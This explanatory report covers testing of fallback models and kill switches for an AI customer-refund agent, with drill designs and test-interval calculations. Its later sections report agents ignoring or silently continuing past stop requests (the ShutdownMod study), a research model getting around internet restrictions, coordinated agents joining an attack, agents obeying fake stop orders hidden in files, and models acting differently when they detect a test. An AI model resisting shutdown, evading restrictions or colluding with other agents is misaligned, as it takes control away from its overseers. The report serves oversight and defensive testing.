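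Engineers can generate the false answers with a model. Microsoft's *Test my app with language model failures* describes a tool that prompts a model to give incorrect responses that are as realistic as possible. The tool has 15 failure patterns, including contradictions and misread requests (Microsoft, 2025). Some of these failures are much easier to catch than others, so the shop should also write its own examples, based on refund decisions its agent has got wrong.

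These answers must not reach customers. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* tags injected responses with a special header as a safeguard, and the shop could have its program block any tagged answer at the last step. But the shop must hide the tag from the detector, which will otherwise pass the test by reading the tag instead of checking the answer.

### Where to run the test

Few teams seem to run such tests at all. According to Huo and colleagues, only about 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover qualities such as security, speed and resilience, and most of those concern security. A team that does test its fallback can choose among four settings:

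| Setting | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests before release | Whether the program switches on a known error and survives a malformed reply | Changes a provider has made since someone wrote the test |
| A staging copy of the system | How the whole path behaves, including with wrong answers and fake payments | Expired live keys, real limits, and the variety of real requests |
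| A small share of live traffic | Whether today's keys, prompts and models serve real customers | Capacity, and faults that need many simultaneous failures |
| A scheduled period of heavier failure | How queues, limits and staff cope with substantial load | A full outage at peak, when A's other customers also turn to B |

For the third setting, Pan suggests sending 0.5–1% of traffic through a staged failure. For the fourth, he suggests a recurring slot, such as a Wednesday afternoon, when a higher percentage of requests time out. Before launch, he also wants a rehearsal in staging that lasts longer than the provider's longest past outage, typically several hours. These are a practitioner's rules of thumb, and he offers no data comparing them with other choices.

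Netflix uses its platform to test fallbacks on live traffic. In one example from Basiri and colleagues, engineers break the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. The platform randomly picks 1% of users to experience the failure and another 1% as a control group, and gives each group its own small set of servers. Viewers in the first group should lose their place in the film but still be able to watch it. If they start noticeably fewer videos than the control group, the fallback has failed. Engineers have used such experiments to find wrongly set timeouts and services that were more critical than their owners had intended.

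The method can miss failures even at Netflix's scale. In one experiment, the system coped well when a service returned injected errors. But those errors did not represent what happened in a real incident, when all of the service's servers were missing from the internal directory. The method can also miss failures that affect small groups. If one brand of television stops working completely, the total number of video starts barely changes. Likewise, the shop could miss that model B handles Finnish badly if the test includes only a handful of Finnish customers.

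### Amazon's guidance for agents

AWS asks teams to inject faults at least once a month and to hold a *game day* every quarter, in which operations staff deliberately cause failures in an environment like the live one. The monthly tests check the fallback, while the game days also test the written procedures, alerts and the team's response under time pressure. AWS also asks teams to run the tests automatically before each release and to block the release if they fail.

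AWS sells the fault-injection and evaluation services that its guidance recommends, so it profits if readers follow the advice. It cites no evidence that a month is the right limit. The requirement for written criteria is more convincing because it applies whichever tool a team uses. Blocking releases is also sensible, but agents vary between runs, so a rule that one bad answer stops a release would block healthy software at random. The threshold should be a share of many runs.

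The guidance recommends running the monthly experiments outside production, so that they don't cause the incidents they are meant to prevent, but Pan and Gabrielson both want to test with live traffic. The two approaches find different faults. A staging copy is the right place to test wrong answers and other dangerous failures, but it usually has its own access keys, so it can't show that model B's live key has expired. A shop that can run only one more test after its automated ones should probably choose the live one, as long as B's refunds wait for approval.

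### A 1% test of the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent handles 100,000 customer requests a day. The shop sends 1% of them, or 1,000, to model B by staging an error from model A, and follows another 1,000 as a control group. About one request in five involves a decision about a refund. Before the test, the team sets three pass marks:

- **Switch-over time:** 95% of customers receive B's first reply within 8 seconds when A returns an error, or within 30 seconds when A times out.
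- **Answer quality:** the share of conversations that reviewers rate acceptable is at most 5 percentage points below the control group's.
- **Wrongly issued refunds:** B grants a refund that the policy forbids in fewer than 0.5% of refund decisions.

The shop can easily judge the first in a day, because 1,000 waiting times are enough. Judging the second depends on how many conversations the shop reviews. If about 90% of answers are acceptable, reviewing 200 conversations from each group leaves a margin of error of about six points on the difference between the groups, which is larger than the drop the team wants to detect. Reviewing all 1,000 in each group reduces the margin to under three points.

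Refunds take the longest to test. Model B makes about 200 refund decisions in one day of testing. By the statistical rule of three, if an event has not occurred in *n* independent cases, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Even if all 200 decisions are correct, the limit is therefore 1.5%, so the error rate could still be three times what is permitted. On a day when B handled everything, 1.5% would mean 300 wrongly issued refunds. The shop needs about 600 decisions without an error, or three days of testing, before it can claim to meet the third pass mark.

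### Why 1% says nothing about 100%

The shop could pass all three marks and still have a fallback that fails in a real outage. At its busiest, the shop receives 300 customer requests a minute, and each takes three or four model calls, so it needs about 1,000 calls a minute. Its contract with model B's provider still allows only the original 100 calls a minute. The 1% test uses about 10 calls a minute, so it never comes near the limit. If model A failed completely, model B's provider would reject nine out of ten calls.

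The rejected calls can then make things worse. *ContinuityBench* reports a case in which 100 conversations switched at once to a service that accepted 15 requests a minute. Each rejected request waited exactly two seconds and tried again, so they all returned together, over and over, until the gateway crashed. The remedy was the random wait that Google's Service Control had lacked, added to a delay that doubles after every failure:

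waiting time = min(30, 2ᵃ + *r*) seconds

Here *a* is the number of the attempt, counting from zero, and *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. The first wait is between one and two seconds, and later waits grow to a maximum of thirty. But if the shop needs 1,000 calls a minute and is allowed only 100, retrying doesn't add capacity, and the calls waiting to be retried form a growing queue.

Some faults appear only under heavy load. An early prototype in the same project preserved conversations almost perfectly with five running at once, but its preservation rate fell to about 28% with 100. The conversations shared a store of histories, and when many switched to the second model at the same moment, it received fragments of other people's messages. The mistake was in the test software rather than a commercial product, but a shop's own program could easily contain a similar one and show customers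 each other's complaints. Hochstein (2018) also says in *What I have learned doing chaos at Netflix* that some problems appear only when many calls fail. Amazon's shipping-speed outage was one such problem, since a test that broke a single cache would have passed.

To measure capacity, the shop has to apply the full load. It can send model B artificial requests at the peak rate for ten minutes, with the payment tool disconnected and the provider's agreement. It can also raise the share of live requests sent to model B in steps, from 1% to 10% to 50%, stopping if rejections appear. Neither test reproduces the extra traffic that other companies would send to model B during a real outage of model A. Staff who can answer the web forms from a 1% test may also be far too few for all 100,000 requests.

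### The customers in the test group

Live tests expose customers to failures they didn't agree to. On the invented figures above, if model B's answers are acceptable four percentage points less often than A's, about 40 customers a day get a bad answer that A would have got right, and they gain nothing from the test. The usual defence is that an untested fallback may fail all customers at once, and that a staged failure can be scheduled for when engineers are at work. This justifies a live test only for what tests that don't affect customers can't reveal. Staging an error the program has never handled, without first trying it on a copy, exposes customers to harm needlessly.

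Netflix limits the harm its experiments can do. They run only on weekdays from 9 to 5, and together they may affect at most 5% of traffic in any region. None may run while engineers are moving traffic away from a troubled region. The platform also stops an experiment automatically if it harms customers too much. To detect this, it counts successful and failed video starts every second, because the company's ordinary measurements can be five minutes old. But because a single faulty device can produce a burst of errors, Basiri and colleagues had to raise the stopping threshold substantially to avoid false alarms, so the safeguard reacts later than they wanted.

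A small test can also affect more users than intended. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter from a book on such experiments, describes some that were meant for a small percentage of users but reached more because one failure caused others, and that needed an emergency stop. The refund shop should therefore be able to switch off its injector without relying on the system under test.

The shop can make its own test easier on customers without giving up much. On most days it can stage errors instead of timeouts, which saves each customer up to twenty seconds of waiting. Staff can review and approve model B's refunds before the shop pays them. The shop can also exclude customers who are already in a dispute, but then it won't learn how B treats angry customers, some of whom will write in during a real outage.

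If a single worse answer could injure someone, as on a medical advice line, the operator can run a *shadow test*. The program sends model B a copy of each selected conversation, blocks B's tools, and shows its reply only to reviewers. This exposes an expired key or an unsuitable prompt without affecting anyone. It doesn't test the switch to B, and it tests B only one reply at a time, because the patient never sees B's answer and so never responds to it.

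## How is a kill switch tested without causing the harm of a real shutdown?

A team can test a fallback on 1% of traffic and leave everyone else alone, but a stop order affects every customer. If the duty manager stops the live refund agent, customers who had no complaint lose the service. If the switch is broken, the team finds out only when the agent keeps paying out real money. Engineers can avoid both problems by having the duty manager use the same controls as in an emergency to stop an agent that is serving invented customers.

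### A stop drill, step by step

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, sketches such a drill for broadband companies. An authorised employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, with a notice to a supplier still pending and an account update still queued, and withdraws its permission halfway through. The article is a commentary and gives no results from a drill, but the design is sound. In the refund shop, it could go like this:

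1. The team creates ten customers whose mailboxes and bank accounts belong to the shop. It lets the agent serve them once without interruption and confirms that every refund and message arrives.
2. It starts the same work again. The agent has ten refunds to pay, a notice that will wait five minutes in the mail queue, and an address change that another program will carry out fifteen minutes later. It also hands a question about a lost parcel to a second agent.
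3. After the fifth refund, the duty manager gives the stop order. A colleague notes when she decided and when she set the flag.
4. The colleague checks the result without relying on the agent's own screens or reports.
5. After at least fifteen minutes, the team restarts the agent and watches whether any cancelled work comes back.

The uninterrupted run matters because an empty mailbox proves nothing if the notice would never have arrived.

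To check the credentials, the colleague tries the test agent's payment credential from another machine. The payment provider should refuse it. The colleague should also try the agent's refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. NHIMG, which publishes a journal on the digital identities of software and AI agents, advises revoking both kinds. It also warns against merely marking a credential as inactive in a dashboard, because the agent may still be able to use it.

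To check for queued and delegated work, the colleague looks at the test mailbox, the customer's address record and the parcel company's system. To check whether anything restarts, the colleague sends a message from an invented customer, which would normally start the agent, and reboots the server. ServiceNow has separate controls for ending an agent's current run, switching off the trigger that starts it and disabling the agent. If an administrator only ends the current run, the next event may start the agent again.

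The colleague checks the logs against the bank statement. If the statement shows six refunds and the log shows five, the log is incomplete. The log should also continue after the stop order, since an investigator will mostly want to know what happened in the minutes that followed.

The duty manager should have to work out which agent to stop during the drill. The security company CrowdStrike now sells a kill switch that stops an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts its network access. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga objects that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. Telling the manager in advance would leave that untested. The team could instead run three test agents, make one break the refund policy, and show the manager only the complaints.

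### Why a green dashboard is not proof

Dashboards often show that an action was ordered without confirming that it happened. When the manager clicks "stop", her screen may turn green as soon as the database accepts the new flag, before any copy of the program has read it. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article, describes a worse, hypothetical case in a military logistics system. The operator withdraws the system's authority to redirect shipments and the main interface confirms the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The shop has a similar gap because its stop screen covers only the agent, while the pending notice sits on a mail server.

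A dashboard can also make a successful stop look like a failure. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes Control Room, OpenAI's system for stopping its research jobs, announced in November 2026. Each job has an identifier, and the engine that runs the model checks with a central service that the job may continue before fulfilling a request. After a stop order, the service denies permission and the engine refuses the request, but the job's own code keeps running. A screen that lists running programs would still show the job as active, although it can no longer get output from the model.

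After a shutdown, the remaining code may still act on output it received earlier, so a "running" or "stopped" status doesn't show whether the kill switch worked. The shop has to check the bank account, the mailbox and the customer records.

### Agents that work together

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this kind of test a "stand-down drill" and says organisations must run it while their agents are working as a team. It cites an investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They were research agents with reduced safeguards, so the shop shouldn't expect its agents to do the same. But testing the agents one at a time would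 have revealed little about what they could do as a group.

Ordinary software design can also let work continue after a stop. Suppose a coordinating agent hands refunds to three others. If the manager stops one of the three, the coordinator gives its unfinished refund to another. If she stops the coordinator, the three may finish the refunds they already have. The forbidden refund can therefore still go out even if each agent passes its own stop test.

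The team can't test every combination of stopped agents. With four agents there are 15 combinations (2⁴ − 1), and with ten there are 1,023. The team should at least test stopping the whole group, the coordinator alone, and one other agent alone. When it stops the whole group, it should check that the stop command reaches each agent directly, because a coordinator that has already halted can't pass it on.

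### Time to stop, in seconds and dollars

A drill mainly measures how long the system takes to stop, counted from the decision to stop it, and what actions it still takes after that decision. The team should count those actions and work out what they cost. Both measurements should come from records kept outside the system, such as the bank statement, and the team has to synchronise its clocks before the drill.

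The team should also calculate what it expects to find. Suppose 30 workers, which are copies of the agent's program, handle refunds around the clock. Each keeps its own copy of the stop flag and checks it before starting a refund. A new flag takes 30 seconds to spread through the system, and the workers read it every 60 seconds. A refund call that has started runs for 90 seconds and ends with the payment. In the worst case, the last refund goes out after

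30 + 60 + 90 = 180 seconds

The shop pays 20 refunds a minute at $40 each, so up to 60 refunds, or $2,400, go out in the three minutes after the manager sets the flag. If she takes two minutes to set it after deciding to stop, refunds can continue for up to five minutes after her decision, and the total refunded rises to as much as $4,000.

Half of the 60 refunds come from calls that were already running when she set the flag. Spreading the flag faster does nothing about those, as the table shows:

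| Design | Last refund after the flag is set | Refunds, at most | Cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 180 seconds | 60 | $2,400 |
| The flag spreads instantly | 150 seconds | 50 | $2,000 |
| Workers read the flag every 10 seconds | 130 seconds | 43 | $1,720 |
| Workers check their copy again just before paying | 90 seconds | 30 | $1,200 |
| The manager also revokes the payment credentials after one minute | 60 seconds | 20 | $800 |

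A second check just before payment halves the cost and needs very little code. Revoking the credentials reduces the cost further, but only if the payment provider checks them at the moment of payment. If it checks them when the call begins, calls already running will still result in payments. The team can find out which by revoking a credential while a test refund is under way. None of these figures covers refunds already in the provider's queue, which the manager has to cancel separately.

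A drill with one worker will usually make the switch look faster than it is. A single worker waits 30 seconds for the flag to spread, then takes an average of 30 more to read it and 45 to finish its current call, for a total of 105 seconds. But the shop has to wait for the slowest of its 30 workers, which typically takes about 160 seconds. The team should repeat the drill at different moments and record the longest time, not the average.

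### What a 35-second stop leaves out

OpenAI has published such a figure for Control Room. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the company says a job can make no further progress after a maximum of 35 seconds from when the system receives a stop instruction. The delay arises because the system stores permissions for a short time to handle the number of requests. The shop's workers cause a similar delay by keeping copies of the flag.

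CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after someone or something has decided to intervene, and that OpenAI has disclosed no independent results on how the system performs under different conditions. The figure also measures only how long it takes to cut off the model's output, so it isn't a full time to stop as this report defines it. After the cutoff, the job's code might still send an email the model wrote a minute earlier.

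People can take much longer to act than the software. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, its monitoring system detected a research model getting around internet restrictions, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and NDTV reports that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said there had been confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. Eurasia Review reports that in July, the UK's AI Security Institute ended its test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers.

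Some drills should therefore begin with an alarm instead of a stop order. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to identify a false alarm, which may suit a research laboratory, where many alerts have harmless causes. If the refund shop allowed the same 30 minutes, its agent could pay 600 refunds, or $24,000, before anyone decided to stop it.

### Cutting the network and the link to the model

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, ahead of formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Its main requirement for stopping an agent, quoted in Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, is that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Because ending the agent's process may not be enough, the NCSC also wants controls that rapidly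 restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the infrastructure that runs the model.

These two cuts affect different parts of the refund agent, so the shop should test each one alone before combining them. If the team cuts the network, the program can't reach the payment provider or the mail server. But it also can't send its logs, so the team may have no record of what the program did after the cut. Some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so a payment call that is already open could still finish. A test with a refund under way would reveal both problems.

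If the team cuts only the link to model A, running tool calls continue, and the program may switch to model B. The drill should therefore confirm that the kill switch blocks every model the program can call and that customers get the web form.

The shop can make these cuts harmlessly if the test agent has its own section of the network. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also recommends separating the agent's execution, its supporting infrastructure and the model service where possible, which lets the team cut off the agent without cutting off the order database. Turner adds that the NCSC wants networks to refuse all connections except those on an approved list. The team can then isolate an agent just by emptying its list and closing any open connections.

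The NCSC presents its advice as provisional because good practice is likely to change as evidence accumulates, but it is firmer about the need to prepare. In a separate statement on recent AI incidents, NCSC technology chief Ollie Whitehouse called for clear response plans and warned against relying only on detecting problems after they happen. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* quotes Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx, who says someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". The shop should settle the duty manager's authority to stop the agent before a drill, and the observer should note whether the manager still had to ask anyone for permission.

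### Partial stops and the full stop

According to Axios, MuleSoft reserves its largest stop, which halts an entire company account, for emergencies. An operator can practise smaller stops often and with little disruption, but it may most need the large one when something goes badly wrong. Cloudflare's switch had worked several times before it failed on a new type of rule, so success with one size of stop is weak evidence that another will work.

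A common compromise is to use a *test tenant*, a separate customer account on the same platform with its own agents, credentials and invented data. The options compare as follows:

| Test | What it exercises | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| One live agent | Live settings and one set of live credentials | Whether the order reaches every copy, and whether other agents take over the work |
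| One region | The order's spread to many copies, and the local staff's response | Other regions, which may simply pick up the stopped region's customers |
| A test tenant | The whole procedure, including the largest stop, without harming customers | Live credentials and permissions, real queues, and the number of agents in live service |
| A full stop | Every known and unknown copy, and the whole service's move to the form | A stop during an attack, at peak load, or while the login system is down |

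Only a full stop can reveal a copy that nobody has listed. Suppose an engineer started an extra worker during last year's sales and forgot about it. It doesn't appear in any drill plan, so every partial test passes. After a full stop, the number of new refunds should fall to zero and stay there, and any refund that still appears will lead the team to the forgotten worker. OpenAI faces the same problem on a larger scale and constantly checks for models running outside Control Room, its shutdown system, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

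The team should also find out what happens when the stop mechanism fails. The Insider reports that a Control Room outage blocks all model requests until Control Room recovers, at least for research on OpenAI's most advanced models. The shop can test how its own system handles such a failure by switching off the flag service for the test tenant and checking that the workers halt once their copies of the flag are too old.

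A full stop does the least harm when traffic is low. If ten requests a minute arrive at 4 a.m., a ten-minute stop sends 100 customers to the web form, compared with 3,000 at the peak of 300 a minute. But fewer staff are at work at night to deal with surprises. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests initially running experiments with agents in office hours for this reason. The shop could do its first full stop on a quiet weekday morning and move to nights later.

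When planned maintenance requires taking the agent down, the shop's engineers can also use the kill switch instead of the normal shutdown procedure. Customers lose nothing extra, and the team tests a full stop under live conditions. The team should restart the workers gradually to avoid the kind of overload that Google's restart caused in Iowa.

### Whether the model obeys a stop request

All these drills test whether people can cut an agent off, not how the agent responds when someone asks it to stop. Studies have found that some models interfere with shutdown. *ShutdownMod* measures a more basic problem, which is how often an agent fails to comply with a request to stop after receiving it.

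The researchers take a recording of an agent doing a task, such as fixing a bug, cut it partway through, insert a stop request and ask a model to continue. The model can stop, postpone the stop, refuse it, or ask the surrounding software to check the request's digital signature, which shows whether the request came from the authorised operator. Any further work on the task counts as non-compliance. The software blocks the model's commands, so they cause no harm.

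The researchers tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three collections. They used six versions of the request, from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget for processing text, and inserted each at ten points, which makes 63,000 tests in total. They also had two other models judge how much each conversation looked like a test:

| Source of the recordings | Non-compliance, all models | Highest rate for one model | Judges' score (1 = surely a test) |
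|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 0.8% | 3.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 0.95 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks | 3.6% | 11.7% (Qwen 3.8 27B) | 0.98 |
| SWE-chat, real developers' sessions with coding agents | 1.4% | 6.1% (Qwen 3.8 27B) | 0.79 |

GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three. The wording of the request strongly affected some models' results. In the SWE-chat sessions, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of the plain stop requests, far above its average. A developer who tests only one wording on one kind of task could easily miss such failures.

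In the SWE-chat sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the software had checked the signature and confirmed that the stop request was genuine. In the two sets of benchmark tasks, most non-compliant agents kept working without refusing or postponing the stop, so an operator who searches the logs for refusals would miss them.

The researchers also ran tests in which the agents had no way to verify the stop request. Non-compliance on the command-line tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. These runs were smaller and differed in a few other respects, so the exact increase is uncertain. An agent has some reason to be cautious, because it can't know who wrote an unsigned request. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files that the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. Anyone who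 could insert text into a customer's complaint might be able to shut down an agent as obedient as Gemini. A stop drill should therefore include a forged order that the agent should ignore. Tsipursky recommends a similar test with a malicious instruction hidden in a document.

It is unclear whether the models detected that they were being tested, because the scores in the table come from the judges, who may have noticed more or fewer signs of a test than the models did. The judges rated the SWE-chat tests about as natural as ordinary conversations from real use, which averaged 0.81. They rated the other two collections as much more like tests. Models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, so the low rates in those two collections are weaker evidence of how agents would behave in the shop.

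### Stops that depend on cooperation

Even if each agent rarely fails to comply, the chance that at least one does grows with the number of agents. Suppose the shop stops its 30 workers by asking each one to halt, and each fails to comply 0.3% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one worker carries on is 1 − 0.997³⁰, or about 9%. At the 1.4% average for the SWE-chat sessions, it is about 34%. Real failures probably cluster, since one badly worded request could affect all the workers at once. All 30 workers would then halt more often, but when a stop failed, more of them would carry on.

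Compliance in *ShutdownMod* also means only that the model gave the right reply. *ShutdownMod* notes that this does not show that the process shut down and stayed down. A refund agent could agree to stop while its last five payments were still in the queue. All the recordings involved software work, so the rates may not carry over to customer service.

Asking the agent to stop is still a useful first step. An agent that cooperates can finish writing a customer's record and leave a note for the staff, whereas a sudden cut may leave the record half-written. The shop could block the agent's payment tool, give it ten seconds to finish, and then cut it off regardless of its reply. According to NDTV, OpenAI's Control Room also works without the job's cooperation.

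The shop should test the cut with an agent that ignores instructions to stop. In the test tenant, engineers can replace the model with a short script that requests another refund every few seconds, regardless of any message it receives. If the refunds stop, the outside controls stopped them.

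## How often should the tests run?

A hidden failure can occur at any time after a passed test, so the interval between tests affects how long a standby path stays broken. Engineers who protect chemical plants and oil platforms have a standard way to calculate the effect of this interval. It comes from two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards: IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, which covers the process industries. According to Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* (2019), IEC 61511 tells operators to use this calculation to set their test frequency.

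### The share of time a path is broken

Suppose hidden failures arise at a constant rate λ, and the operator runs a test every T and immediately repairs whatever it finds. At time t after a test, the probability that the path is broken is 1 − e^(−λt). Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, average this over the interval between two tests. The result is the path's average unavailability:

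U = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, this is close to λT/2. A failure between two tests happens, on average, about halfway through the interval, so it goes unnoticed for about T/2.

Suppose the refund shop's kill switch develops one hidden failure every two years, so λ is 0.5 a year. This rate is invented for the example. The last column assumes that the shop needs the switch once a year:

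| Time between tests | λT/2 | Exact value | Days broken per year | A real stop fails about once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2 | 210 years |
| One month | 2.1% | 2.1% | 8 | 49 years |
| Three months | 6.3% | 6.0% | 22 | 17 years |
| One year | 25% | 21% | 78 | 5 years |

The IEC standards grade safety functions by average failure probability. According to *Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017), a rarely used function needs a probability below 10% for the lowest grade and below 1% for the next. The shop's switch would reach the lowest grade with monthly or quarterly tests, the next grade with weekly tests, and no grade with yearly tests. The shop doesn't have to meet these standards, but they show that testing such a switch yearly would be too infrequent for a chemical plant.

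The formula leaves out repairs, which add roughly λ times the repair time to the fraction of time the switch is out of action. If the shop takes a week to fix each fault, that adds about 1% of the year, though the staff at least know the switch is out.

Tests should also be much more frequent than real emergencies, so that the shop finds faults before an emergency happens. If model A fails every month, as Pan's estimate of provider reliability suggests, a monthly test of the fallback path will often come too late. The shop should test that path weekly or daily. It can test a kill switch less often if it needs the switch only once a year.

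### A better test or a more frequent one

So far, the calculation assumes that each test reveals every hidden failure. If a test has coverage *c*, it reveals only that share, and the rest stay hidden until something else exposes them after a longer time L, such as a complete overhaul. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, add the two parts:

U ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2

Suppose the shop's monthly test reveals 80% of failures, and the rest go unchecked for three years. The failures it can reveal contribute about 1.7%. The others contribute 15%, for a total of 16.7%, or about 15% with the exact formula. The shop could try several ways to reduce this:

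| Test plan | Average unavailability |
|---|---|
| Monthly test with 80% coverage | 15% |
| Daily test with 80% coverage | 14% |
| Three-monthly test with 95% coverage | 9% |
| Monthly test with 80% coverage, plus a complete test every year | 6% |
| Monthly test with 95% coverage | 5–6% |

Running the same test thirty times as often barely helps, but a better test helps much more, even if the shop runs it only a third as often.

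*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a valve that must close in an emergency. Staff can test it fully only when the plant shuts down, every four years. With illustrative failure rates, the valve is unavailable 3.2% of the time if that is the only test. If staff also move it part of the way every three months, the figure falls to 1.5%. Even hourly partial tests would not bring it below 1.4%, because a partial movement doesn't show whether the valve closes completely.

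To estimate coverage, Rausand and Lundteigen multiply each failure type's share of the total by the chance that the test detects it, then add the results. For example, the shop might guess that 40% of its fallback's hidden failures are expired keys and 30% are changed interfaces, and that its test always detects both. Another 20% are unsuitable prompts, which it detects half the time, and 10% are capacity shortages, which it never detects. The coverage is then 40 + 30 + 10 + 0 = 80%. The shares are guesses, but writing them down shows the team that it should add a load test before it runs the existing test more often.

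Rausand and Lundteigen split the chance of detecting a failure into two factors: whether the failure would show up during the test and whether the reported result is reliable. A stop drill that relies on the agent's own dashboard would score poorly on the second.

### When the test disables the path

A test can make a standby path unavailable while it runs. Suppose that during a stop drill, the shop connects the duty manager's stop screen to the test agents, so that she can't use it to stop the live agent. If each drill takes time τ, the average unavailability becomes

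U ≈ λT/2 + τ/T

Longer intervals increase the first term and shorter ones increase the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T = √(2τ/λ)

If a drill takes one hour and the switch has one hidden failure every two years, the best interval between drills is 187 hours, or about eight days. The switch is then unavailable 1.1% of the time, compared with 2.2% for monthly drills and 4.2% for daily drills. If the drill took only a minute, the best interval would be about a day.

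Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981), in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, derived this rule for standby equipment in nuclear plants and showed that an interval close to the best one works almost as well. The shop could test at any interval from five to twelve days without raising unavailability by more than 10%. In one of their examples, even if the true failure rate were three times higher or lower than the best estimate, using the interval calculated from that estimate would raise unavailability by no more than 20%. An operator with only a rough idea of λ can therefore still choose a reasonable interval.

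If the shop's manager can abandon a drill and return the screen to the live agent, Lofgren and colleagues multiply τ by the probability that this fails. With a 10% chance of failure, the best interval between one-hour drills drops from eight days to two and a half.

The other adjustment is for mistakes made during testing. *Human error considerations in determining the optimum test interval* models inspections that overlook a fault or leave a working system broken. Suppose that after one drill in fifty, someone forgets to reconnect the stop screen to the live agent, and nobody notices until the next drill. This adds about two percentage points of unavailability whether the shop tests weekly or yearly. With monthly tests, that would roughly double the unavailability, so the shop should check the live connection at the end of every drill.

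A drill in a test tenant with its own stop screen leaves the live switch available. Then τ is zero and the limit comes from the cost of staff time. If each drill costs C, a failed stop costs H, and the shop needs the switch D times a year, the cheapest interval has a similar form:

T = √(2C/(λDH))

Suppose a drill costs $400 in staff time, and a failed stop lets the agent pay forbidden refunds for another 30 minutes, which costs $24,000 at the rate used earlier. If the shop needs the switch once a year, it should run a drill about every three months. If a failed stop cost $1 million, it should run one about every two weeks. An agent that can do more damage needs more frequent drills even if its switch is equally reliable.

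### Two stops, tested in turn

If either setting the stop flag or revoking the payment credentials is enough to stop refunds, the shop is unprotected only when both methods are broken. If the two fail independently and are tested monthly, both would be broken only about 0.05% of the time.

Shared faults matter more. If 10% of hidden failures disable both stops, for example because both depend on the same login system, these failures add 0.21%, about four times as much as the independent ones. Lundteigen and Rausand find a similar pattern in a system that needs two of its three components to work, where shared faults account for about 87% of the unavailability.

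If the shop tests the flag on the 1st of each month and the credentials on the 15th, it runs the same number of tests but has a chance to catch a shared fault every two weeks. The total falls from about 0.26% to 0.13%. The shop should still test both together occasionally, since the manager will probably use both in an emergency.

### Finding the failure rate

All these results depend on λ, which the shop doesn't know. In industry, an operator can estimate it by counting failures across many similar devices. Green and Bell give an example in which 750 devices have 14 dangerous failures over ten years, which is enough for a simple estimate. They recommend a more careful statistical method if there are ten failures or fewer.

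The refund shop has one kill switch. If it passes twelve monthly tests in a row, then by the rule of three the shop can be 95% confident only that the switch fails less than three times a year. A switch that failed three times a year would be broken about 11% of the time, even with monthly tests. The shop would need six years without a failure to show that the rate is below one every two years, and by then it would have replaced most of the system. A company with thirty similar agents could collect the same evidence in about ten weeks if their switches fail independently.

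The shop can start with a guess and correct it. Hauge, Lundteigen and Rausand (2009), in *Updating the failure rates and test intervals in the operational phase*, describe a method for oil and gas equipment that combines an assumed failure rate with the failures observed so far. With their suggested settings, the shop would treat its guess as if it had already seen one failure in two years:

- After a year without failures, it has one failure in three years. The estimated rate falls to 0.33 a year, and the monthly interval can grow to about six weeks.
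- After a year with two failures, it has three failures in three years. The estimated rate rises to one a year, and the interval shrinks to about two weeks.

Hauge and colleagues let an interval at most double or halve at each change, so a lucky year can't lead an operator to drop most of its tests. They also round down to a standard interval. In their example of 35 valves with one failure in three years, the calculation gives 22 months between tests, and they choose 18.

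Copying another industry's interval is risky unless the failure rates are similar. The examples below come from sources already mentioned and are worked calculations, not legal requirements. The last column shows how often the shop would have to test its switch to match the equipment's unavailability from hidden failures:

| Equipment | Assumed time between hidden failures | Test interval | Matching interval for the shop |
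|---|---|---|---|
| Standby component in a nuclear plant (Lofgren and colleagues) | 38 years | About 2 months | 4 days |
| Safety valve in a subsea well (Lundteigen and Rausand) | 14 years | 6 months | 26 days |
| Blowdown valve on an oil or gas installation (Hauge and colleagues) | 39 years | 12 months | 19 days |
| Emergency valve in a process plant, without partial tests (HSE) | 63 years | 4 years | 47 days |

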